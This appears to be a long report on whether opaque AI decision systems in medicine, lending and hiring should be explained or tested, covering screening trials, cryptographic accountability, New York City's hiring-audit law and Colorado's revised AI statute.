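Doctors have sometimes relied on theories that turned out to be wrong. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, on the theory that this would stop the cancer coming back, until trials showed otherwise. Researchers also gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They ended the trial early because more people were dying in that group than in the control group. Because an explanation can be convincing but wrong, London puts more weight on trials.

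London thinks regulators should approve a system only for particular tasks, as they approve a drug for particular illnesses. He also wants developers to test it on varied groups of patients, compare it with current practice in a trial, and keep checking it once doctors are using it. If an opaque system meets these requirements and is more accurate than a simpler one, he thinks choosing the simpler one harms patients. He limits the argument to fields where people know little about causes, unlike engineering, where people can explain why a bridge will stand. Lending is probably more like medicine, since nobody has a detailed theory of why people repay.

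Buijsman (2023), in *Why and How Should We Explain AI?*, objects to comparing a drug with a decision. A doctor who prescribes lithium can explain that the patient has certain symptoms and that lithium has helped others who had them. A system that makes the diagnosis takes over some of that reasoning. London could reply that "this system is right about 95% of patients like you" is the same sort of reason. That seems fair for a typical patient, but someone with a rare condition needs to know whether she is like the patients in the trial, which is hard to judge without knowing what the system relied on.

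### Robbins and Krishnan

Robbins (2019), in *A Misdirected Principle with a Catch*, argues that the need for an explanation depends on the decision, not on who or what makes it. One of his examples is software that listens to emergency calls for signs of cardiac arrest. By the figures he cites, it recognises 93% of cases, against 73% for human operators, and does so 30 seconds sooner on average. Robbins thinks only its accuracy matters. He says the same of software that examines photographs of moles, because the worst result of a positive finding is a biopsy. His reasoning leaves out the risk that the software passes a cancerous mole as harmless, in which case the patient may get no biopsy.

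Robbins counts refusing a loan among the decisions that need an explanation, and concludes that lenders should not use opaque machine learning to make that decision. He thinks explainable machine learning would be pointless too. To judge whether an explanation is acceptable, someone must already know which considerations should count, and a programmer could then write those into an ordinary program.

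Buijsman replies that people can often judge reasons without being able to write down rules. Most people can tell whether someone drives well, but few could write a program that drives. A lender's employee may know that income and debts should count and star signs shouldn't, but not know how many points each €100 of income is worth. Machine learning can estimate that from past loans.

The philosopher Maya Krishnan makes a more general argument in *Against Interpretability* (2020). She argues that people want interpretable systems as a means to other goals, which they can often reach directly. To prevent discrimination, they can compare results between groups and examine the training data. For justifying belief in an output, she points to *reliabilism*, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that is usually right, whether or not the believer can say why. Pedeferri's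 summary, also titled *Against Interpretability* (2021), quotes her as saying that her paper "does not make a decisive case" for abandoning the concept of interpretability.

Krishnan also considers how a doctor should combine her own judgement with a system's output. It helps to know which facts each of them used, and testers can find that out without following the system's calculations. If the doctor and the system used different facts and still agree, she can be more confident. Buijsman thinks this approach fails when they use the same facts and disagree. Two doctors in that position would ask for each other's reasons.

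Other reliabilists require more than good test results. *Beyond Transparency* (Durán, 2026) defends *computational reliabilism*, and an earlier version of that theory also based reliability on expert knowledge. Software that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even if it scored well in tests, because experts know that faces are not a sound guide to crime. But applying the standard requires knowing that the software uses faces. Reliabilists therefore need some information about a model's inputs, even if they don't need an account of its calculations.

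### Breast cancer screening with and without AI

Some of the best recent evidence for London's view comes from a Swedish trial of about 106,000 women, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) report in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Researchers randomly assigned half the women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram. For the other half, an AI system rated each image's risk. One radiologist then read the low-risk images and two read the high-risk ones, and the system marked suspicious areas for them.

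Screening found 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group. In both groups, 98.5% of the women without cancer got a clear result, so the higher detection rate did not bring more false alarms. According to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026), interim results had also shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload.

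A woman whose cancer the system helped to catch may not care that nobody can trace how it rated her image. But every mammogram in both groups was read by at least one radiologist, so the trial compared radiologists who had AI with radiologists who did not. ecancer quotes Gommers as saying that the trial does not support replacing health professionals with AI. The marks on the images also showed the radiologists where to look, which is a simple kind of explanation.

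The difference in percentages may also overstate the benefit. Screening found 76 more cancers in the AI group (338 against 262), but only 11 fewer came to light in that group in the two years after screening (82 against 93), a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers assigned women to the groups at random, so about the same number in each should have had cancer. Some of the extra cancers therefore probably grew so slowly that they would have stayed hidden for more than two years, and finding those early may or may not have helped.

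Even so, this is the right kind of test, because an accurate system does not guarantee accurate decisions. Buijsman describes a 2023 experiment in which people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. Those working alone were right 55.5% of the time. Those advised by a system with 86% accuracy were right only 53.9% of the time, because they usually kept their own answer when the system's was different. In another experiment, with 181 professional recruiters, those with a more accurate system made worse choices than those with a less accurate one, apparently because they made less effort. If a lender's employees make the final decisions, the accuracy of its model alone is a poor guide to how good those decisions are.

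This gives defenders of explanation a way to argue on London's terms. In *The virtues of interpretable Medical AI*, Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard point out that clinicians may prefer interpretable systems to more accurate opaque ones. If doctors ignore the more accurate system, patients may do better with the one their doctors will use. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* adds that even approximate explanations can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI. Most of the studies Buijsman cites found that standard explanations helped little or not at all, but a few found that explanations designed for the task did help. Someone who cares only about results should favour explanations wherever trials show that they improve decisions.

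### Whether accuracy requires opacity

London's argument matters most if people have to give up accuracy to get a model they can understand. In *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions* (2019), Rudin denies that they usually do and calls the idea of a necessary trade-off a "myth". One of her examples is COMPAS, the program in the Loomis case. On records from Florida, three short rules about age, sex and past offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. She suggests that the law could forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an interpretable one performs equally well.

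Later research mostly supports her for data that fit in a table, such as incomes and debts. In 2024 Sven Kruschel and colleagues compared interpretable and opaque models on 20 such datasets and found no strict trade-off between performance and interpretability. Buijsman cites four earlier studies that found no clear trade-off either. But one of them, by Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022), complicates the arguments of both sides, because people in two public policy settings understood the supposedly opaque models about as well as the supposedly interpretable ones.

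There is also evidence against Rudin's position. Andreas Fuster and colleagues found in 2022 that a complex model predicted defaults on American mortgages somewhat better than a traditional statistical one, although Black and Hispanic borrowers were less likely to gain from the change. Simple models seem to have even more trouble matching complex ones on images. In 2024 a team that included Rudin published a simplified version of a system that predicts breast cancer from mammograms. Given one woman who would get cancer within a year and one who would not, the simplified version gave the first a higher risk 79% of the time, compared with 84% for the original.

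Even a small loss of accuracy affects people, since one percentage point on 10,000 loan applications means 100 more wrong decisions. A lender can measure the loss by building both kinds of model and testing them on the same records. If they do equally well, it has no performance-based reason to choose the opaque one. If the opaque model is more accurate, someone has to decide how much accuracy to give up for an explanation. A later section discusses what the public would choose.

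### Proving that everyone got the same rule

A good test result does not show that a lender uses the model that passed, because the lender could use a different one for certain customers. Publishing the model would let people check, but lenders want to keep their models secret. *Accountable Algorithms* (Kroll, Huey and colleagues, 2016) proposed a way to use cryptography to check a rule while keeping it secret.

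The method uses two tools. The first, a *commitment*, works like a sealed envelope. Software combines the lender's rule with a random number and turns them into a short code. Nobody can work out the rule from the code, and the lender can't later produce a different rule that matches it.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Suppose a woman wants to show a colour-blind friend that two balls have different colours, without telling him which is which. He holds them behind his back, swaps them or not, and shows them to her again. She can always tell whether he swapped them if the colours differ, but if they match she can only guess, and her chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is less than one in a million. A lender can't repeat this test with every customer, but some proofs need no exchange of questions and answers, so the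 lender could send one as a file along with its decision. *The Promise of Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2022), a law review article, also covers these "noninteractive" proofs.

For loans, the method might work like this:

1. Before it considers any applications, the lender publishes a commitment to its rule.
2. When someone applies, the lender also commits to the data it will use about her.
3. It applies the rule and sends her the decision, with a proof that the committed rule gives this result for the committed data.
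4. She, or a consumer group acting for her, checks the proof with ordinary software.
5. If there is a dispute, a court can order the lender to open the commitments, and can be sure that it is seeing the rule the lender used.

Even if a school publishes its lottery program, an official could rerun the draw until his nephew wins a place. To prevent this, the official also has to commit to a random number in advance and combine it with another that outsiders choose afterwards.

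The proof shows that the lender fixed its rule in advance and applied it to this customer as it did to everyone else. The lender can also prove certain facts about the rule. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a blog post on the same work, recommends that overseers think in terms of *invariants*, facts that hold whatever data the system receives. For example, an invariant might be that changing an applicant's sex never changes the result, although this would not rule out discrimination through other facts that correlate with sex.

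Such proofs might have helped in Houston, where SAS could have proved that it calculated the teachers' scores correctly without revealing its trade secrets. Teachers would still have needed a way to check the data.

A proof would also fail to protect the refused loan applicant if the lender's data were wrong. The lender's rule does give 0.76 for an income of €2,100, so the proof would be valid even though the refusal was wrong. The applicant could discover the mistake only if the lender also showed her the data it had committed to. A proof also doesn't show that a rule is fair or lawful. The Australian government could have proved that it averaged everyone's income in the same way, but that would not have shown that the averaging was lawful.

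These proofs were once far too slow for most uses, but they no longer are. In 2020 Jiaheng Zhang and colleagues took 250 seconds to prove how accurate a secret decision tree (a branching set of yes-or-no questions) was on 5,000 cases. In 2024 Haochen Sun and colleagues needed just under 15 minutes to prove a single run of a language model with 13 billion parameters. In 2025 Google began adding zero-knowledge proofs to its Wallet app so that people could prove their age without revealing their date of birth. By 2026, the computation required should not stop a lender with a fairly simple model, but it could still be a serious obstacle for an employer that screens CVs with a large language model. The bigger obstacle may be that lenders have little reason to offer such proofs, since none of the credit or data protection laws described earlier requires them.

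### Changed conditions and the wrong target

The test results for any model a lender commits to come from past cases, often from somewhere else. In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues checked a program that hundreds of American hospitals used to predict sepsis. At the hospital they studied, it missed 67% of the patients who developed the condition and did much worse than its developer had reported.

London proposes testing systems where people will use them and continuing to test them. Kristina Lång, who led the Swedish study, also wants continuous monitoring of AI in screening. Monitoring works best when mistakes show up quickly. A lender that makes five-year loans may not learn that its model has gone wrong until it has used the model on several more years of applicants.

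Using a model can change the conditions it was tested under. In 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues described a model that rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than others. In the records these patients did die less often, because hospitals sent them straight to intensive care. But if a hospital had used the model to decide whom to send home, some patients with asthma might have died. Testing on past records would not have revealed the danger, since the model predicted those records well. Someone who could see how the model treated asthma might have noticed it at once.

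London replies that the model correctly predicted what it was trained to predict, which was who would die under the usual care. The mistake would be to use it for a different task without testing it on that task. That is correct, but hospital staff can follow this advice only if they realise that the tasks differ, which is easier to notice with an understandable model.

A model can also do well on its tests but predict the wrong thing. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues examined a program that helped American hospitals choose patients for extra care. It predicted how much each patient would cost, about equally well for Black and white patients. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so the program underestimated how much care Black patients needed. Correcting this would have raised the share of selected patients who were Black from 17.7%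 to 46.5%.

The researchers found the problem by comparing the program's scores with patients' medical records, without needing an explanation of how the program worked. Krishnan could fairly claim this as evidence for her view. But an auditor who had tested only the cost predictions would have approved the program. Someone has to decide what a system should achieve before anyone can test whether it does.

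### The borrowers a lender never observes

Robbins asks how anyone would know that a lender had wrongly refused someone. The Swedish researchers could count the cancers that screening missed because most of them were found later. A lender sees which approved applicants repay but learns almost nothing about those it refuses. Suppose it approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 7,200 of those 8,000 repay. It knows it was right about 90% of the people it approved, but not how many of the other 2,000 would have repaid.

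Suppose a lender's model recommends refusing 2,000 applicants. The lender could refuse them all and check whether they borrowed elsewhere and repaid. But those who found another lender may have been better risks than the rest, and their loan terms may have been different. A more reliable method is to approve some of the 2,000 at random. If the lender approves 200 and 110 repay, and the model had predicted about 110 repayments, its estimates are right on average for the people it normally refuses.

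The experiment leaves the lender with 90 bad loans and 90 people with debts they can't repay. The lender could reduce the damage by including only applicants just below its threshold, but it would then learn nothing about those further down. Courts can hardly release dangerous defendants at random for an experiment, so researchers have instead used differences in how lenient judges are. If similar defendants come before a strict judge and a lenient one, the lenient judge's cases show what happens to some of the people the strict judge would have detained.

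London's comparison with medicine is therefore weaker for lending and bail than for diagnosis. A lender that calls its model 90% accurate may have measured this only on people it approved, which leaves out anyone who would contest a refusal.

### What an average leaves out

Even a complete and honest test gives only an average. A Spanish trial of 31,301 women, which Allegretto describes in *Mammography AI approach finds more breast cancers, reduces workload*, went further than the Swedish one. Under the AI process, mammograms that the system rated as low risk counted as normal without any radiologist looking at them. For comparison, two radiologists also read every mammogram in the standard way. Detection rose from 6.3 to 7.3 cancers per 1,000 women, but the share called back for more tests also rose, from 4.8% to 5.5%.

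OncoDaily's *AI-Based Triage and Decision Support in Mammography and Digital Tomosynthesis* reports that 54 cancers were found only with AI and 24 only with standard reading. The AI system had rated 11 of those 24 as low risk, but radiologists in the trial caught them. If a clinic used only the AI method, those 11 women would be told that all was well. They would be worse off than with standard reading, even though the AI method would still be better overall.

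Lending has the same problem. Suppose auditors test a lender's system on sample cases whose correct answers they know, and find that 5% of its refusals are mistaken. If the lender has refused 2,000 people, it has wrongly refused about 100 of them, but the audit doesn't identify which ones. The lender could tell all 2,000 that there was a 95% chance it had treated them correctly, but the 100 still wouldn't know that their own refusals were mistaken.

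Defenders of testing can reply that no procedure is perfect. Buijsman connects their view with the philosopher John Rawls's idea of *imperfect procedural justice*, according to which a criminal trial is just if it convicts the guilty and frees the innocent often enough. But courts with a good record still hear appeals, and that record would not justify ignoring a prisoner's new evidence.

The reply does show why testing matters. If the lender improved its system until only 2% of refusals were mistaken, about 60 fewer people would be wrongly refused, and none of them would have to complain first. Explanations sent to all 2,000 might help fewer people, since some would not read them and others would not notice the error.

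An audit can also lead to redress if the lender acts on it. Checking 2,000 files for ten minutes each would take about 333 hours, or nine weeks' work for one employee. If the auditors found that most of the mistakes came from one supplier's income records, the lender could start with those files. The applicant whose file shows €2,100 might then hear from the lender before she knew anything was wrong. The next section covers whether legally required audits have led to this kind of redress.

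## What mandated audits have delivered

New York City was the first place in the world to require bias audits of hiring software. Its Local Law 144 has applied since July 2023. Academics and state auditors who examined the law found few published audits and very little enforcement, and none of them reports that an audit led an employer to reconsider a rejected applicant.

### What an auditor can see

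An auditor's findings depend heavily on what the company lets her see.

| Access | What she can check | What she can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs: records of past decisions, or the results of test cases | Error rates and differences between groups | Failures on untested cases, and records the company left out |
| The model itself | Which inputs make it fail, and sometimes why | Whether the company trained it to predict the right thing |
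| Training data and development records | The choice of target, the quality of the data, and problems the company already knew about | What has happened since the company began using the model |
| Records of use | Where staff set the cut-off and how often they overrule the score | Faults that have not yet affected anyone |

In 2024 Stephen Casper and colleagues argued that a rigorous audit requires access to more than a model's outputs. An auditor who sees only outputs must guess which cases will cause trouble, and the model may do well on all of them but fail on others. With access to the model itself, she can calculate which changes to an input affect the result most, and use this to search for failures. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see development records, such as the company's own test results, because auditors can use them to decide where to look.

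Outputs are especially unreliable if the company chooses which ones to hand over. Suppose an employer selected 400 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 women, then gave the auditor a sample of 300 men and 300 women, with 100 selected applicants in each group. Every record would be genuine, but the auditor would conclude that the tool treats men and women alike. In 2020 Kazuto Fukuchi and colleagues showed that a company could choose such a sample to otherwise resemble the full records, so that the manipulation was hard to detect. An auditor could prevent this by drawing the sample herself.

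An audit can work from outputs alone when outsiders choose the test. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru collected their own set of photographs and used it to test programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The programs made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. When Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test, the three companies' error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. Programs from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively. No law required these audits, and the auditors never saw the models, but the companies could not choose the data or stop publication.

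### The impact ratio

Bias audits of hiring tools often use the *impact ratio*, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 applicants from one group (40%) and 90 of 300 from another (30%). The second group's impact ratio is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. American federal guidelines from 1978 treat a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination. The tool would have met that benchmark by selecting 96 people from the second group instead of 90.

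The ratio does not account for how many people applied. If the tool had selected 20 of 50 applicants from the first group and 9 of 30 from the second, the ratio would still be 0.75. But if the tool were equally likely to select any applicant, a gap this large would occur by chance more than a third of the time in the small sample and less than 1 time in 200 in the large one.

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144, inadvertently illustrates the problem in its *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023). In one worked example, a tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women, giving them an impact ratio of 0.789, just below the four-fifths threshold. Selecting one more would have raised the ratio to 0.90. These women make up less than 2% of the data, and the rule lets auditors leave out the ratio for any group that small, but the employer must then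 publish the group's numbers and the auditor's justification.

Some hiring tools give each applicant a score and leave the employer to set a cut-off. For these tools, the rule compares the share of each group that scores above the median for all applicants. This can hide a large difference among the top scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The ratio of the two shares is 1.00. But if 16 of the 20 highest scorers are men, and the employer interviews only those 20, it will interview 16% of the men and 4% of the women, a ratio of 0.25.

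The ratio also doesn't account for applicants' qualifications. One comment in DCWP's *Public Comments Proposed Rules Related to Automated Employment Decision Tools* objected that the audit "equates bias with score or categorization differences by group". A low ratio could reflect a real difference in experience between the groups of applicants. A tool could also select men and women at the same rate even though the women were better qualified, and the audit would show no disparity. The ratio is most useful as a reason to investigate further, which usually requires more than the tool's outputs.

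### Local Law 144 on paper

New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) requires an independent auditor to test an automated employment decision tool's effect on people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023) explains that an employer or employment agency may not use a covered tool in the city without an audit from the past year and the required notices. The employer must publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates about the tool at least ten business days before using it. An employer that violates the law can face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

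The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and DCWP defines that phrase narrowly. A tool meets the definition only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. A score weighted at 40% is therefore covered if an interview and a CV count for 30% each, but a score weighted at 45% is not covered if an interview counts for 55%. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their tools, and they don't have to tell anyone what they decided.

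The rule bars anyone who helped build or sell the tool, or who has a financial stake in the vendor or the employer, from auditing it. But it lets the vendor or employer choose and pay the auditor. The audit requires only outputs and applicants' demographic data, so the auditor does not need to see the model.

Several employers can also share one audit. Suppose a large employer uses a tool to select 400 of 1,000 men and 400 of 1,000 women, and a small one uses it to select 40 of 100 men and 20 of 100 women. The small employer's own ratio is 0.50. In the combined figures, the tool selects 40% of the men and 38% of the women, a ratio of 0.95. The small employer can publish the combined result as long as it gave the auditor its own data.

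Neither the law nor the rule sets a pass mark. In the city's other worked example, a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit" has a ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. An employer could publish that figure, keep using the tool and still comply with Local Law 144, although it might lose a discrimination case. The law gives candidates little directly. The notice must explain how to request an alternative selection process, if there is one, but DCWP says employers don't have to provide one.

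### Eighteen audits from 391 employers

In a 2024 study, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Nobody could tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because an employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might have decided that its tool was outside the law's definition, or might be ignoring the law. Wright and colleagues call this *null compliance*.

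Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.80. The tools may have been fair, but Wright and colleagues suggest that the results could reflect employers' discretion over whether the law covers their tools, since an employer that expects a bad result has a strong reason to decide that it doesn't.

In another study that year, Lara Groves and colleagues interviewed 16 people who worked with the law, including auditors. Auditors had trouble getting data from employers and vendors, and people in the field disagreed about who counted as a legitimate auditor. Groves and colleagues also blamed industry lobbying for a definition so narrow that most companies thought their tools were exempt. They concluded that the law had failed to create an effective auditing system.

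### What the Comptroller found

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of New York City's enforcement of Local Law 144 from July 2023 to June 2025. The city had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the potential violations concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting.

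These are potential violations, and one company may account for several, so the report does not show that 17 of the 32 companies broke the law. The sample also leaves out the employers most likely to have broken it. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a consultancy that advises on such audits, note that the city took the 32 names from academic and civil-liberties publications listing companies with published audits. Neither the city nor the Comptroller learned anything from this exercise about companies that had not published an audit.

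The city relied mainly on complaints to find those companies and received only two, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), a local news report. The Comptroller's staff tested the complaint system by calling the city's 311 hotline about hiring tools, and DLA Piper reports that 75% of the calls never reached the right agency. One caller was told to complain to the employer.

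Even a perfect hotline might have received few complaints. A candidate who sees no notice can't tell whether an employer is hiding a tool or doesn't have one. If she finds an audit, she would need some statistical training to recognize that it pooled the wrong data.

Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the City Council that the agency she then led was "not a subject matter expert" in AI or discrimination. The city had given it no new resources when the law passed. Another city office had technical staff who could have helped, but the Comptroller found that the agency seldom consulted them.

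The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It fully accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations and partly accepted another. It promised to track complaints properly, monitor whether employers renewed their audits each year and get technical advice. But it declined to research why so few people complained, to create a process for finding violations without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had found. Better complaint handling will make little difference if complaints remain rare.

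### What the city has done since

Samuel Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, became the agency's commissioner in January 2026 and has been much more aggressive than his predecessors. Gibson Dunn's *New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership* (2026) describes a settlement of more than $5 million with food delivery platforms and a judgment of more than $2.2 million in penalties against an employment agency that charged job-seekers illegal fees, but it mentions no case under Local Law 144.

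In May, *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine* (Levine, 2026) gave the City Council a long list of enforcement actions, none of them under Local Law 144. Levine's agency may have warned employers privately, but it had publicised its other work energetically. It then had 409 staff and authority to employ 561, so its capacity may improve. In August, Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) was still warning employers about what would follow "if" the agency carried out the Comptroller's recommendations.

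Officials have since given hiring tools more attention. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reports that, around the start of October, Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasised enforcing existing laws. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) advised companies to inventory their automated hiring tools and noted that the agency had a new research and analytics division.

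New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also requires research on how such tools affect employees. A bill introduced in May would create an AI oversight office within the agency. According to Hoodline, the office would take complaints and recommend enforcement but could not impose penalties itself.

### Who decides what an auditor publishes

Local Law 144 requires employers to publish only a summary of the audit results. The rule requires the summary to include, among other things, the source of the data and the ratio for each group, so an employer can't publish only the favorable figures. Employers can keep the full audit private, along with any tests the law doesn't require. In the Workday case, attorney-client privilege let a company withhold its bias tests even from the people suing it.

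Without such a list, the company can decide how to present its audit. In 2021 the hiring software company HireVue announced that an outside auditor had found that its assessments worked as advertised on fairness and bias. The policy researcher Alex Engler objected that the audit had covered only one use, assessing early-career candidates, and that the announcement made it sound much broader.

For a 2022 paper, Sasha Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini surveyed 152 people involved in algorithmic auditing and interviewed ten leaders in the field. They recommended formal accreditation for auditors and a law requiring companies to disclose the main findings of their audits for others to examine.

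AI developers have published some of the most detailed terms for outside assessors, although those assessors look for dangers in new models rather than examine decisions about loans or jobs. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that it had given six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic compared them to examiners who work inside a bank. It can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

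OpenAI described its own terms in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026). It has agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

These assessors have far more access than Local Law 144 guarantees an auditor, and they can publish in their own words. But the arrangements are voluntary, and each company chose its own assessors. Readers can't tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing result. In trade secret disputes under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority or court sees the information and decides.

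### Bad audits or bad enforcement

Most of New York's failures seem to come from weak enforcement. Because the law lets employers stay silent, the agency needed to seek them out, but it waited for complaints. It has done much better with delivery platforms, partly because it monitors their compliance and can require monthly reports. The city could take a similar approach to hiring by requiring every large employer to submit either an audit or a signed statement that it uses no covered tool. A false statement would then be an offence that the agency could prove, and null compliance would largely disappear.

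Even perfect enforcement would leave other weaknesses. Employers could still pool their data and keep using a tool with a very poor ratio. The audits would still omit age and disability, so they would not help the older applicants in the Workday case. Nobody would have to contact the people a faulty tool had rejected.

Published ratios could help those people indirectly. A rejected applicant who learned that her group's ratio was 0.58 would have some of the evidence for a disparate impact claim, and the Workday plaintiffs have struggled to get statistics. But the more an audit would help plaintiffs, the more reason an employer has to avoid publishing it.

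New York's experience is therefore poor evidence against auditing in general, because the city produced so few audits and hardly checked them. It does count against a design in which the employer decides whether the law applies, pays the auditor and need not act on the result. The photograph tests had none of these features, and the companies improved their programs. But they faced bad publicity about a product they sold, and a small employer that rents a hiring tool may care less about such publicity.

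### Colorado drops its assessments

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 that relied partly on companies examining their own systems. It would have required deployers of systems used for important decisions, such as those about jobs and loans, to have a programme for managing the risk of discrimination and to complete an impact assessment at least once a year. In May 2026 the state replaced it with the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

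| | 2024 law | 2026 law |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management and impact assessments | Required | Not required |
| Notice that a system is in use | Required | Required |
| Information after a refusal | The principal reasons, and how the system contributed | A plain description of the decision and the system's role, with more about the system and data on request |
| Correcting wrong data | Yes | Yes |
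| Human review | If technically feasible | If commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days to put things right |

The older law therefore already included notice and human review. The new law requires less explanation, since a deployer no longer has to state its principal reasons for a refusal, though federal law still requires lenders to do so. The state attorney general must write rules on what the disclosures should contain, and these might restore some of the detail.

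Nobody knows how well the older duties would have worked. Their start was postponed to 30 June 2026, and the repeal, read literally, takes effect only in January 2027. The duties may therefore have applied for six months, which is too short to learn much.

The change looks sensible if the assessments would have been mostly paperwork. A company could have written its own, without having to publish them or hire an independent auditor. A refused applicant would never have seen these documents, and in exchange she keeps rights she can use. If her lender had the wrong income on file, she could ask for her data, have the figure corrected and request a review.

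The definition of that review is strong. The reviewer must have the authority to override the decision and the training to review it, must consider the available primary evidence, and must not simply defer to the system. The reviewer must also be able to learn the main factors behind the output, but the Colorado General Assembly does not expressly guarantee the applicant an account of them.

On a less favourable reading, Colorado removed the only part of the law that made companies look for problems no individual can see, such as a model that underestimates everyone from one neighbourhood. Companies still have some reason to test for such problems, because discrimination law still applies to them and the new law voids most contract terms that would make someone else pay for a vendor's or deployer's own discrimination.

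The new rights may also be hard to enforce. An employer with 50,000 applicants could argue that reviewing rejections is not commercially reasonable. The law doesn't cover fraud prevention, so a person whom software wrongly suspects of fraud may have no rights under it. An applicant who gets no answer can't sue under the new law and must rely on the attorney general to enforce it, although she keeps any claims she has under other laws. Legislators budgeted $46,190 for enforcement in the first financial year, assuming the work would take 40% of one person's time. The law applies for only half of that year, but the budget is still very small for a statute that covers jobs, loans, housing, insurance, healthcare, education and public benefits.

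Connecticut has made a similar choice for employment. The Washington Legal Foundation reports that the state's new law, which applies from October 2027, requires notices but no bias audits. Legislators also dropped an earlier provision requiring employers to state the core reasons for an adverse decision. Courts may consider a company's bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

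Legislators in both states reduced requirements for explanation and testing together. New York has shown that a duty achieves little when the responsible agency doesn't look for violations, and Colorado has given its new duties to an office with less than half of one employee's time to enforce them. From January 2028, Colorado's attorney general must report each year on how many cases the office has brought and how many companies it has given time to comply.

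## Explanation and public trust

Colorado's yearly enforcement reports could help residents by giving them a reason to trust or distrust the companies that make decisions about them. In *What makes a Good Auditor?* (2009), the philosopher Onora O'Neill argues that people benefit from trusting someone only if that person deserves it. Investors who trusted Bernard Madoff lost billions, and parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine put their children at risk of measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she calls the popular aim of having more trust misconceived and argues that people should aim to trust the trustworthy and no one else.

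If a lender's explanations persuade customers to trust it while its records are full of mistakes, those customers were better off when they were suspicious. A good explanation may even lower trust. When journalists explained how Robodebt averaged people's incomes, Australians had good reason to trust the scheme less.

Some experiments on explanation and trust test users, such as a loan officer who sees a model's recommendation and can overrule it. Others test decision-subjects, the people a decision is about, who can only accept it or challenge it. Surveys cover the general public, including many people who have never knowingly dealt with such a system. An explanation that helps one of these groups may not help the others.

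### Whether explanations help users catch mistakes

A loan officer relies on a model well if she accepts its correct recommendations and overrules its wrong ones. Many researchers expected explanations to help her do this, because she would notice when the model's reasons made no sense.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues tested this idea in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a simple model. Some saw only the model's prediction, while others also saw its formula, including how much it added for each bathroom and square foot. One version of the model used two facts about an apartment and another used eight, but their predictions were almost always the same.

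People who saw the formula of the two-fact model were the best at guessing what it would predict, so they understood it better. But they followed its predictions no more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-fact model, although most participants would have done better by copying the model.

Seeing the formula also made people worse at catching a large mistake. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it greatly overpriced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms. Participants who could see the $350,000 figure corrected the price by less than those who couldn't.

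Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the apartment's odd layout. In their last experiment, a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual almost eliminated the difference. In another, participants wrote down their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than participants in the earlier experiments had. A lender could use either method without explaining its model, by flagging unusual files or by having the loan officer form her own view before she sees the score.

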